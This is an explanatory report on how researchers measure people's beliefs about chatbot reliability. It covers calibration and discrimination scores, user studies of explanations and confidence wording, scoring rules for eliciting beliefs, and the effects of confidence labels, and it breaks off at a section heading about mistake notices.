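# Measuring What People Believe About Chatbot Reliability

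## What a belief about reliability is, and why it is hard to measure

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a system that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to produce a reply piece by piece. A wrong answer often reads as smoothly as a right one, so users have to estimate for themselves how often the answers are correct. That estimate is a reliability belief. It can cover a kind of question (how often does it get tax rules right?) or a single answer (is this deadline right?), and it helps people decide what to check and what to act on.

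To say whether such a belief is too high or too low, a researcher also needs the chatbot's real rate of correct answers, which varies widely by task. *GPT-5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 95.5 out of 100 on one version of HealthBench, 55.0 on the standard version and 31.4 on the hard one. HealthBench awards points when answers to health questions meet set criteria, so these scores are not percentages of correct answers, but they differ too much for a single figure to sensibly describe the model's reliability on health questions.

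Reliability also depends on how a question is phrased and which version of the model answers it. If someone asks for "the filing deadline" without naming a country or a year, the chatbot has to guess. *Même avec un abonnement payant, ChatGPT peut encore vous raconter n'importe quoi* (24matins, 2026) lists ambiguous requests among the things that still hurt ChatGPT's reliability, though this is a French journalist's assessment and gives no error rate. The model version depends on the date and on what the user pays. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI gave free users one new model and its Plus and Pro subscribers another, with a slider for how much effort ChatGPT puts into a reply.

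Beliefs about reliability are also hard to check because there is more than one way to count errors. OpenAI measures both the share of individual claims that are wrong and the share of replies with at least one wrong claim. If 2% of claims are wrong and a typical reply makes 20 claims, about a third of replies contain an error (1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33, assuming the errors fall independently). A user who thinks the chatbot is right 98% of the time and a user who thinks it is right 67% of the time could both be correct. OpenAI also runs these tests on prompts that it picked because they tend to produce errors, and it warns that the results do not reflect ordinary use. A researcher who wants to check people's beliefs therefore does best to build a set of questions with known answers, though the results will apply only to those questions.

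### Belief, trust and reliance

Many studies instead measure trust, a general attitude of confidence. *LLM or Human?* (2026) uses a common definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people whether they agree or disagree with a set of statements. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rate ten such statements from 1 to 5. The statements cover the system's competence and honesty, its developers' good intentions, and whether the participant would feel comfortable acting on what the system provides, but none covers how many answers in a hundred are right.

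Reliance is different again. It is what a person does with an answer, such as adopting it, checking it or ignoring it.

One person can score quite differently on measures of trust, expected accuracy and reliance. Suppose a bookkeeper dislikes the company behind her chatbot and suspects it of misusing her data, so she rates her trust at 2 on a scale of 1 to 5. She can, without contradiction, also expect about 90 of every 100 answers to be correct and never check any of them. A pollster would classify her as distrustful, while a researcher reading her chat history would probably classify her as heavily reliant. Only her 90% estimate can be compared with the chatbot's record. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, she overestimates its reliability despite her low trust rating.

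Nobody could work out her belief from the fact that she never checks, either, because someone with the same belief and more at stake would check everything. Suppose a check takes five minutes and always catches an error. If she is 90% confident in an answer, checking it is worthwhile only if a mistake would lose her more than 50 minutes, since a one-in-ten chance of losing 50 minutes is an expected loss of five. She can reasonably skip the check for a recipe, but not for a client's tax return.

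Survey figures are loosely consistent with this. In KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 46% of people were willing to trust AI systems, while 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. According to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, the survey included more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. But the 66% figure is about AI use at work, so the two percentages may describe different people, and they don't show how many people distrust AI but rely on it anyway.

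In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science, who trusted human teachers more than AI but went to AI more often. Their reasons had little to do with accuracy. AI was available at night, and nobody would judge them for asking. One student called it "terrible at math" but still used it when stuck at 2 a.m. Eight interviews can't show how common this is among students, and the students reported their own habits. Still, the interviews offer a plausible reason why a more accurate chatbot, or a more honest warning, might not change how much people use it.

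Trust and reliance are related, though. In the experiment behind *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants made a choice, discussed it with an AI and then chose again. Of the kinds of trust analyzed, only trust in the AI's competence predicted the final choice, with a coefficient of 0.21, compared with 0.48 for the initial choice. This makes some sense because trust in competence is the kind of trust closest to a belief about reliability, but the link is modest. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites earlier experimental work in which a task's complexity and uncertainty affected how much people relied on AI but had no significant effect on how much they trusted it.

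Behavior is also an imperfect measure of belief. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify users' replies in a large collection of real conversations. They kept 368,644 replies that followed a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of those, the user visibly checked the answer ("what is your source?") or challenged it. The other 71.3% count as accepting the answer, even if the user looked it up elsewhere without saying so. A reply of "are you sure?" is also weak evidence of low belief, because it could come from someone who is 95% confident but is asking about a drug dose.

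High reliance isn't always bad, either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that tried to measure whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. A person who accepts everything from a very accurate system will do well on most tasks without telling good advice from bad. To detect this, an experimenter has to know which advice was wrong and, ideally, what the person would have decided alone.

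All of these depend on what psychologists call a mental model: a person's picture of what a system can do, where it fails and why. A user who knows that chatbots sometimes invent references has a reason to doubt a citation but not a summary. However, a better mental model may not lead to better checking. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 people who wrote cover letters with an AI assistant. Half watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half also learned how it works. The researchers then planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of its suggestions. The better-informed group understood the system better, but they tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions and their letters contained more errors.

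That study was small, and its eight-person pilot had the opposite result, with flawed suggestions making up 11% of what the better-informed participants accepted and 22% of what the rest accepted. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh and found that those who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT a little less (3.06 on a five-point scale, against 3.35 for the others). Greater understanding went with lower trust in this survey and with less careful checking in the first study. Neither team asked participants to estimate the rate of correct answers, which could have been compared with the actual rate in a way that a trust score can't.

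### Calibration and discrimination

When people give their confidence as percentages, researchers can grade calibration and discrimination separately. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If someone is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers they rate at 70% confidence will be correct. Discrimination is the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

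Two users might each rate their confidence in 100 chatbot answers, 80 of which are right. User A gives every answer 90%. User B gives 90% to each of the 80 right answers and 40% to each of the 20 wrong ones.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the 80 right answers | 90% | 90% |
| Confidence in the 20 wrong answers | 90% | 40% |
| Average confidence | 90% | 80% |
| Average minus actual accuracy | +10 points | 0 |
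| Calibration error (0 is best) | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.5 | 1 |

Person A overestimates the chatbot's reliability by 10 points and can't tell which answers are wrong. Person B's average estimate is exactly right, and B can tell right answers from wrong ones.

The last two rows use measures from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), which applied them to the calibration gap, the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own internal confidence. To calculate calibration error, the researcher sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages those distances, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. A has one bin, with 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, so its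 error is 0.10. B has two bins. Its 80 answers at 90% confidence were all right, a distance of 0.10, and its 20 answers at 40% confidence were all wrong, a distance of 0.40. Its error is therefore 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.16.

So B has the worse calibration error, even though B is by far the more useful judge. B is too cautious about the right answers and too generous to the wrong ones. These mistakes cancel in the overall average but not within the bins, so a judge's average can match the chatbot's accuracy even when the judge is poorly calibrated.

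The discrimination score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A scores 0.5 because every comparison is a tie, while B scores 1 because the right answer always received more confidence. B can catch every error by checking the 20 doubtful answers, but A must check all 100 or risk missing some. If A lowered the figure to 80% for every answer, A's calibration error would be zero, but A still could not tell which answers were wrong.

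This limits what a poll can measure. A pollster who asks "out of 100 answers, how many are right?" would hear 90 from A and 80 from B, but would learn nothing about B's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. To measure discrimination, people must judge particular answers that the researcher already knows to be right or wrong, and filling calibration bins takes many such judgments. Steyvers and colleagues gave each participant 40 questions, which was still too few to compute calibration error for each person, so they computed it for whole groups.

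### The target moves

The 80% changes over time, although the discussion so far has treated it as fixed. Nicolas (2026), in *ChatGPT*, reported that in May 2026 OpenAI began replacing ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5.3 Instant, with GPT-5.5 Instant, which was supposed to invent fewer facts. The rollout was gradual, so for a while two people using "ChatGPT" on the same day could have had different models. OpenAI's August document lists separate May and June updates of GPT-5.5 Instant. It then lists GPT-5.6 Sol, which had an August version for ChatGPT while a July version of the same name stayed in use in OpenAI's coding tool.

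In September, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* listed factuality among the advances. GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol a week later. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), the new model lowered the "hallucination rate" on the testing company's own benchmark from 60% to 54%. This rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of admitting that it doesn't know, when it fails to give a right one. It is not the share of all answers that are wrong. On October 7, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) described another update. A survey respondent is unlikely to know which of these versions they are rating.

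Changes to a model can be big enough to make an accurate belief inaccurate. OpenAI reported that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on its difficult prompts. If the chatbot in the example had the same reduction, its 20 wrong answers in 100 would become 8, and its accuracy would be 92%. A user who had correctly settled on 80% would now be 12 points too low. User A, who still says 90% for every answer, would go from 10 points too high to 2 points too low without learning anything. A belief can also become too high without any change in the model, if a person forms it by asking about recipes and then applies it to tax law.

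The group of people who use chatbots also changes between polls. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reported a Pew Research Center poll from February 2026 in which 49% of US adults had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. If the earlier 33 in every 100 adults expect 80% of answers to be right, and the 16 who have joined them expect 60%, the average among users would drop from 80% to about 73% even though nobody had changed their mind. Comparing two polls of users would then make it look as if users had lost confidence.

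The same ABC News story reports a finding by KFF, a health policy research organization, that 56% of people who regularly use chatbots for health information felt confident they could tell what was true from what was false. This figure is easy to misread because it measures people's confidence in their own judgment, not their belief about how reliable chatbots are. User A might well report the same confidence.

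### Who would use the measurement

Designers need to measure people's confidence answer by answer. If users have high confidence in wrong answers about drug doses and low confidence in wrong answers about history, designers know to add a source or a warning to the answers about drug doses. They can't locate the problem from an overall trust score. Biswas and Lin, for example, found that 31.9% of the chatbot replies they studied invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, and 1.33% included a written-out web address. Some sources may be missing from the saved records, but a designer would want to know whether the wording alone raises people's confidence in an answer.

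A regulator such as the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive marketing, has less use for any one answer. It would want to know what rate of correct answers people expect after seeing a company's message, including any claims the message implies, and what share of the public expects each rate. It would also want to know how the product performs on the same kind of question. That requires a sample that represents actual users and a survey question about rates. A finding such as "46% are willing to trust AI" can't be compared with a product's error rate.

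Courts consider what particular buyers expected of a particular product at a particular time. A judge hearing a case in 2028 about an advertisement from May 2026 would need to know what people expected of the chatbot then, when OpenAI was partway through replacing one default model with another. A survey expert can show the old advertisement to new respondents, but they will have had two more years of exposure to newer models. The expert will have to separate what the advertisement led them to expect from what they have learned since.

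## How confident people are in a single answer

To measure what people believe about one answer, a researcher shows them an answer that she knows to be right or wrong and asks how likely it is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025, did this in five steps:

1. They gave a language model a multiple-choice question and recorded its internal confidence. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the researchers read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to 100%.
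2. They took the most probable letter as the model's answer and prompted the model to explain it.
3. They showed a participant the question, the answer and the explanation, but not the internal confidence.
4. The participant stated the probability that the answer was correct.
5. The researchers compared that number with the answer key, and did the same for the model's internal confidence.

The trivia questions had no lettered options to compare, so the researchers measured the model's confidence by asking it whether its own answer was true or false and using the probability of "true". Most participants knew too little to answer the multiple-choice questions alone, and the researchers told those who saw trivia not to look anything up. Participants therefore had to judge an answer mostly by how it read, as does a user who asks about something unfamiliar and doesn't check.

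### Working out the two scores

Suppose a participant judges six answers, of which three are right. She gives the right ones 95%, 85% and 70%, and the wrong ones 90%, 65% and 30%. The formula for expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here N is the number of answers, M is the number of bins, |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m, conf is their average stated confidence and acc is the share that are right. With bins 20 points wide, her six answers fall into three of them:

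| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 95, 90, 85 | 90% | 66.7% | 0.233 |
| 60–80% | 70, 65 | 67.5% | 50% | 0.175 |
| 20–40% | 30 | 30% | 0% | 0.300 |

Her ECE is 3/6 × 0.233 + 2/6 × 0.175 + 1/6 × 0.300 = 0.225. This equals the gap between her average confidence (72.5%) and the real accuracy (50%), because she is too confident in every bin, so no gaps cancel out. Six answers are far too few for a stable score. With bins 5 percentage points wide, each answer would get its own bin and the same judgments would give an ECE of 0.39.

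The discrimination score is also called the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve shows what share of right and wrong answers a person would accept as she lowers the confidence she requires. The formula gets the same number by comparing every right answer with every wrong one:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{right}} \times N_{\text{wrong}}} \sum_{i} \sum_{j} I(C_i > C_j)$$

C_i is the confidence in right answer i, C_j is the confidence in wrong answer j, and I is 1 if the right answer got more confidence and 0 if it didn't. The example has nine pairs. The right answer at 95% got more confidence than all three wrong ones, while the right answers at 85% and 70% each got more than two of the wrong ones but less than the one at 90%. The right answer therefore got more confidence in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.78. As printed, the formula leaves out the usual half credit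 for ties.

### The gaps between people and models

Steyvers and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini and Google's PaLM 2. The paper refers to GPT-4o mini as GPT-4o, which is a larger model. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were given multiple-choice exam questions in ten subjects from a standard test set called MMLU, and GPT-4o mini was given short trivia questions from TriviaQA. The main experiments had 301 participants, all native English speakers living in the United States. Of these, 122 saw the models' ordinary explanations and 179 saw versions with altered length and wording. The table gives the scores for both groups. "Matched wording" means that the confidence expressed in the explanation was close to the model's internal confidence.

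| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 350 exam | 350 exam | 336 trivia |
| Model's accuracy on them | 55% | 50% | 63% |
| ECE, model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, people, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE, people, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC, model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, people, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
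| AUC, people, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they were more confident in the right one about 59% to 60% of the time (an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60), compared with 50% for guessing and 75% to 78% for the models' internal confidence. Self-rated knowledge of the subject didn't seem to help. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, participants who thought they would get more than half of such questions right had an AUC of 0.600, against 0.579 for the rest, and the study found no good evidence that the difference was real.

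The calibration gap (people's ECE minus the model's) was 0.16 for GPT-3.5, 0.14 for PaLM 2 and 0.02 for GPT-4o mini. ECE ignores the direction of an error, so the small gap for GPT-4o mini doesn't mean that people judged its reliability almost perfectly. On the trivia questions, the model was somewhat underconfident, while people still tended to be overconfident.

I would put less weight on the overconfidence than on the poor discrimination, because of how the researchers picked the questions.

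The researchers chose questions so that every level of the model's internal confidence was equally represented, which meant including far more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o mini got 85% right in the full sample of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% in the 336 that people saw. A participant who knew the model's accuracy on the full sample but couldn't tell which answers were more likely to be right, and so said 85% every time, would have had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.22. The real participants did better, at 0.165. The sampling alone could therefore explain the apparent overestimate on the trivia questions.

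The same explanation doesn't work for the exam questions. GPT-3.5 got 63% of the full set right and 55% of the selected questions, a difference much too small to produce an ECE of 0.264. PaLM 2's accuracy hardly changed. Still, any study that picks hard questions will tend to find overconfidence, because confidence responds less to difficulty than accuracy does. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the hard-easy effect, which psychologists first documented in people.

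### Longer explanations and more careful wording

The 179 people in the second group saw explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each came in a long version (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short version (24 to 34 words) and a bare statement of about nine words with no reasons. People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with bare statements. But the extra text didn't help them spot errors. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference.

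A smaller study with a newer model found a more complicated pattern. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 people to judge 15 GPT-5 answers to critical-thinking questions. The researchers had planted a false conclusion in seven of the answers. The estimated chance of catching an error was 25% for short answers, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones. However, the researchers sorted the answers by length instead of writing each one at three lengths, so each group contained only two or three flawed answers. The flaws in the medium group may just have been more obvious.

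In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, wording strongly affected people's confidence in an answer. People were most confident when the answer included "I am sure", less confident with "I am somewhat sure", and least confident with "I am not sure". The researchers then asked what would happen if the wording followed the model's internal confidence. Participants had seen the wordings at random, so the researchers reused their existing ratings, keeping only those where the wording happened to fit. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" at an internal confidence of 65% or less, "somewhat sure" above 65% and up to 75%, and "sure" above 75%.

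People's scores improved for all three models, as the table shows. These figures slightly overstate the improvement because the researchers chose the cutoffs that worked best on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the average AUC across all the cutoffs they tried was 0.649 and the average ECE was 0.203, both still better than with ordinary explanations. Results were similar for another 81 people, who saw explanations that the models had reworded by a different method.

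Telling GPT-3.5 to sound unsure sometimes changed the content of its explanation as well as the tone. For example, it correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity just after they collide and stick together. But when told to explain briefly why it was not sure, it gave a bad physical argument and ended by naming a different option as correct. Some of the drop in people's confidence may therefore come from worse arguments, though wording also affected confidence in the bare statements, which contained no arguments.

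Better-matched wording also didn't lead participants to choose better answers. They could see that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know what the right one was. A user at home could look up the right answer, but the experiment didn't test that.

Even perfect wording can't make a chatbot's stated confidence more informative than the model's underlying confidence signal. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the typical AUC in published tests at about 0.71, a measure of how well models' confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. In its simulation at that level, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% required withholding 52% of its correct answers.

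Explanations that chatbots word themselves are likely to do worse than Steyvers and colleagues' matched explanations. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) found that on multiple-choice questions the models' internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by their verbal hedges and then the percentages they stated.

They also asked native speakers of seven languages to read hedged answers written by GPT-5 mini and give the lowest and highest confidence that each phrase suggested. The average range was 22 to 29 points wide, depending on the language. Japanese readers gave the most confident phrases lower numbers than other readers did, while Italian and Hindi readers gave the least confident phrases higher numbers. These differences are tentative because each language had only seven to ten readers, but a phrase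 calibrated with American readers may convey a different probability to Japanese readers.

### Newer models and medical answers

All three models in the original experiment are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated it in full on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest follow-up, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), used DeepSeek R1, a model from 2025. In that study, 125 high school graduates each saw eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam with the model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants said whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

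Participants who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of the right ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones. With an explanation arguing for the answer, the figures were 74.0% and 58.0%. For yes-or-no judgments like these, AUC is (1 + share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted) / 2. That gives 0.53 for the answer alone and 0.58 with the explanation. The second value is very close to the 0.59 or 0.60 in the older experiment.

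Palod and colleagues conclude that explanations and reasoning traces (the text a model generates before it answers) persuade people without informing them. Their figures for traces don't fit this conclusion well. People who saw a trace accepted 75.0% of right answers and 54.0% of wrong ones, and acceptance rose only for the right answers. This gives an AUC of about 0.60, the same as for the explanations the paper recommends, which argue both for and against the answer. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

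The choice of questions can make people worse than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw a bare answer agreed with 67.2% of the right ones and 78.2% of the wrong ones, an AUC of about 0.45. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right, and they warn against generalizing from the result. A question that most people get wrong usually has a tempting wrong answer, and the model's mistake may look right for the same reason.

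People judge AI answers much more accurately when they have something to check them against. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), 162 people given supporting information judged answers correctly 81% to 86% of the time, depending on the form the information took. The near-chance scores elsewhere reflect how little people can tell from the answer alone.

MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* describes a study in which 300 people without medical expertise rated replies to health questions. Some replies came from doctors on an online health platform, and the rest came from a language model. Physicians had already labeled each of the model's replies as high or low in accuracy. The full paper, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), reports average trustworthiness ratings of 4.26 for the accurate AI replies, 4.06 for the inaccurate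 ones and 3.85 for the doctors' replies.

The gap of 0.20 between ratings of accurate and inaccurate replies is about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, that would correspond to an AUC of about 0.56, so laypeople seem to have judged medical answers about as poorly as others judged exam questions.

### Rating scales, percentages and counts

The medical ratings share a weakness with trust scores, because they don't correspond to any rate of correct answers. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated the accuracy of chatbot answers they had seen in the past at 3.39 out of 5, which doesn't correspond to such a rate either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants' average confidence in an AI's answers during the experiment was 3.41 out of 5, and their confidence in their own answers was 4.21. That study can show that people trusted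 themselves more than the AI, since they used the same scale for both, but two people who are equally confident may still give different ratings. Ratings do preserve order, though, so a researcher can calculate an AUC from them.

When people state their confidence as a percentage, researchers can compare it with actual frequencies and across people, because probabilities have a well-defined scale, as Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014) note in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, a survey of ways to measure beliefs. But people don't always report the number they believe. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) found that reported beliefs shift toward the middle of the scale, even when payment and misunderstanding can't explain it. If someone who is 95% sure tends to say 85%, a study will understate her overconfidence. Her AUC won't change as long as the shift leaves her answers in the same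 order of confidence.

Some researchers ask for a count instead, because people often handle frequencies better than probabilities. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) told participants to imagine playing a game 100 times and asked how often an AI would predict their choice. This works for a game that can turn out differently each time. A tax filing deadline doesn't vary, so "how many times out of 100 would this answer be right?" only makes sense as a question about 100 similar answers, and each respondent has to decide what counts as similar.

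A count can also refer to answers people have already seen. After 160 rounds, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) asked participants to use a slider from 0% to 100% to indicate how often an AI had been right. Their responses measure an overall impression, and partly memory, but not confidence in any one answer.

Paying people for an accurate count can introduce a different error. In one version of the experiment in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people earned $1.50 if they correctly stated how many of an AI's five guesses were right, and nothing otherwise. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that all five are right, 30% that four are, 20% that three are and 10% that two are. On average she expects four, or 80%, but she is most likely to be paid if she says five, the single most likely number. A researcher would then record her belief as 100%.

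### Paying people to report what they believe

Economists have designed payments that avoid this problem, called proper scoring rules. Under such a rule, a person does best by stating her true probability. In the version that Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested, people compete for a fixed prize of $8, and their statement sets their chance of winning it. Applied to a chatbot, someone who states probability q wins with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and 1 − q² if it is wrong. Here are the chances for a person who really believes that an answer is 80% likely to be right:

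| She states | Chance if right | Chance if wrong | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Someone who is 80% confident and says so has a 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.84 chance of winning the prize, the highest they can get by stating any number. In general, stating q when your true belief is p lowers your chance of winning by (q − p)². Small departures therefore make little difference. Being off by 10 percentage points lowers the chance of winning an $8 prize by one percentage point, which costs 8 cents on average.

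The fixed prize matters because, if the researcher paid out the score in dollars, a cautious person would move her stated probability toward 50% to avoid a very low payment. Schlag and colleagues also describe a logarithmic rule, in which the score depends on the logarithm of the probability a person gave to what happened. Someone who states 100% and is wrong gets a score of minus infinity, so experimenters have to cap the score, and the capped rule no longer strictly rewards honesty.

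Explaining the payments can make the answers worse. Danz and colleagues told people the odds that a randomly chosen urn was red and then asked them to state those odds, so the researchers could tell whether each report was honest. Many participants shifted their reports toward 50% when they saw exactly how the payments worked. False reports were much rarer and showed no systematic bias when the researchers withheld the payment figures. The working-paper version, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), reports an error rate above 40% with full information and finds that only 15% of participants consistently told the truth.

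Payment may not be worth the trouble in an online study. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarizes a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in which complicated payment schemes, despite their theoretical advantages, did not always produce better data than simply asking. But Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which paid reports beat unpaid ones. Steyvers and colleagues paid a flat fee, which gave people no reason to hedge but leaves open how much effort they put into their 40 estimates. A reasonable compromise is to offer a prize under a proper scoring rule and tell people that honesty gives them the best chance of winning, without showing them the payoff table.

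### Watching what people do with the answer

Instead of asking people how confident they are, a researcher can also observe whether they adopt the chatbot's answer. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time, although the model was right only about half the time. Participants could have agreed this often without being very confident in the model's answers. With four options, a person who gives the model's answer a 40% chance of being right should still choose it if she thinks each of the others is less likely. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, but they would have been right 39% of the time if they had followed it.

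Whether people adopt an assistant's answer also depends on how sure they were to begin with. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) corrects for this by recording each person's confidence before the conversation and comparing how often people switch with a chance rate. That rate is (1 − c)/2, where c runs from 0 for a pure guess to 1 for certainty. Someone with c = 0.6 has a 20% chance of switching anyway, so only switching above that rate counts as the assistant's influence. This measures how far the conversation moved people, but a good argument could have moved them as much as a belief that the assistant is usually right.

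Checking has the opposite problem, because people check answers they believe when the stakes are high. A researcher who uses either behavior to study belief should therefore also ask people for their confidence as a percentage, before they look anything up. However, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* put its question about the AI's accuracy at the end, on the suspicion that asking earlier would change whether people followed the AI's advice.

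## What warnings, confidence labels and tone do to belief

Companies present a chatbot's answers with cues about how much to believe them. ChatGPT displays a standing notice that it can make mistakes, and other designs add a confidence label or a list of sources. Tone may also act as a cue, even when nobody chose it to signal accuracy.

A cue can help in several ways, which studies often run together. Suppose a user starts out 90% confident in each of 100 answers, and 80 of them are right:

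| Effect of the cue | Confidence in the 80 right answers | Confidence in the 20 wrong answers | Discrimination | Errors caught by checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Lowers belief in every answer | 80% | 80% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Lowers belief in wrong answers only | 90% | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves belief alone but prompts 30 checks | 90% | 90% | 0.5 | about 6 |

The last row assumes that the user checks randomly chosen answers and that every check works. The across-the-board drop would look like a complete success in a poll, although it leaves discrimination at 0.5.

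*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that nearly all measured reliance, but few directly measured doubt or checking. If people follow fewer wrong answers after a warning, any of the three effects could be the cause.

### Confidence labels

*When Should I Trust This?* reports the largest test of labels, an experiment with 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong drug answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

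One group saw no cue. The others saw a high or low confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons alone, or source icons with a sentence that hinted at high or low confidence. The researchers paired both right and wrong answers with high and low confidence, so they could separate the effect of the cue from the effect of the answer.

On a scale of 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. That is as if 15 people in every 100 had moved their rating by one point. Right answers beat wrong ones by about the same margin, and the researchers found no sign that the label worked differently on right and wrong answers. Adding the two effects together gives these approximate ratings:

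| | High confidence shown | Low confidence shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 3.85 | 3.70 |
| Wrong answer | 3.69 | 3.54 |

A high-confidence label makes people believe a wrong answer about as much as a right answer with a low-confidence label. Labels change belief whether or not the answer is correct, so a high-confidence label helps only if the company puts it on correct answers.

Even perfect confidence labels might not help people much in telling right answers from wrong ones. If every right answer had a high label and every wrong answer a low one, ratings of right and wrong answers would differ by about 0.3 points. If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, discrimination would rise from about 0.55 to 0.59.

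The design of the cue mattered even less. Average accuracy ratings ranged from 3.66 for the bubble and the percentage to 3.79 for source icons alone, and no two designs differed reliably after correction for multiple comparisons.

These effects are much weaker than those of the "I am sure" and "I am not sure" wordings that Steyvers and colleagues tested, perhaps because the tasks differed. Their participants judged 40 answers and could compare one wording with another, while participants here saw a single screenshot and had no stake in the answer. A label may matter more to someone who has seen both levels many times.

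People also disagree about what a confidence figure means. The same researchers interviewed eight AI users. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its work, "so I wouldn't need to do that." Even an accurate label could therefore lead her to check less.

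### The notice that a chatbot can make mistakes

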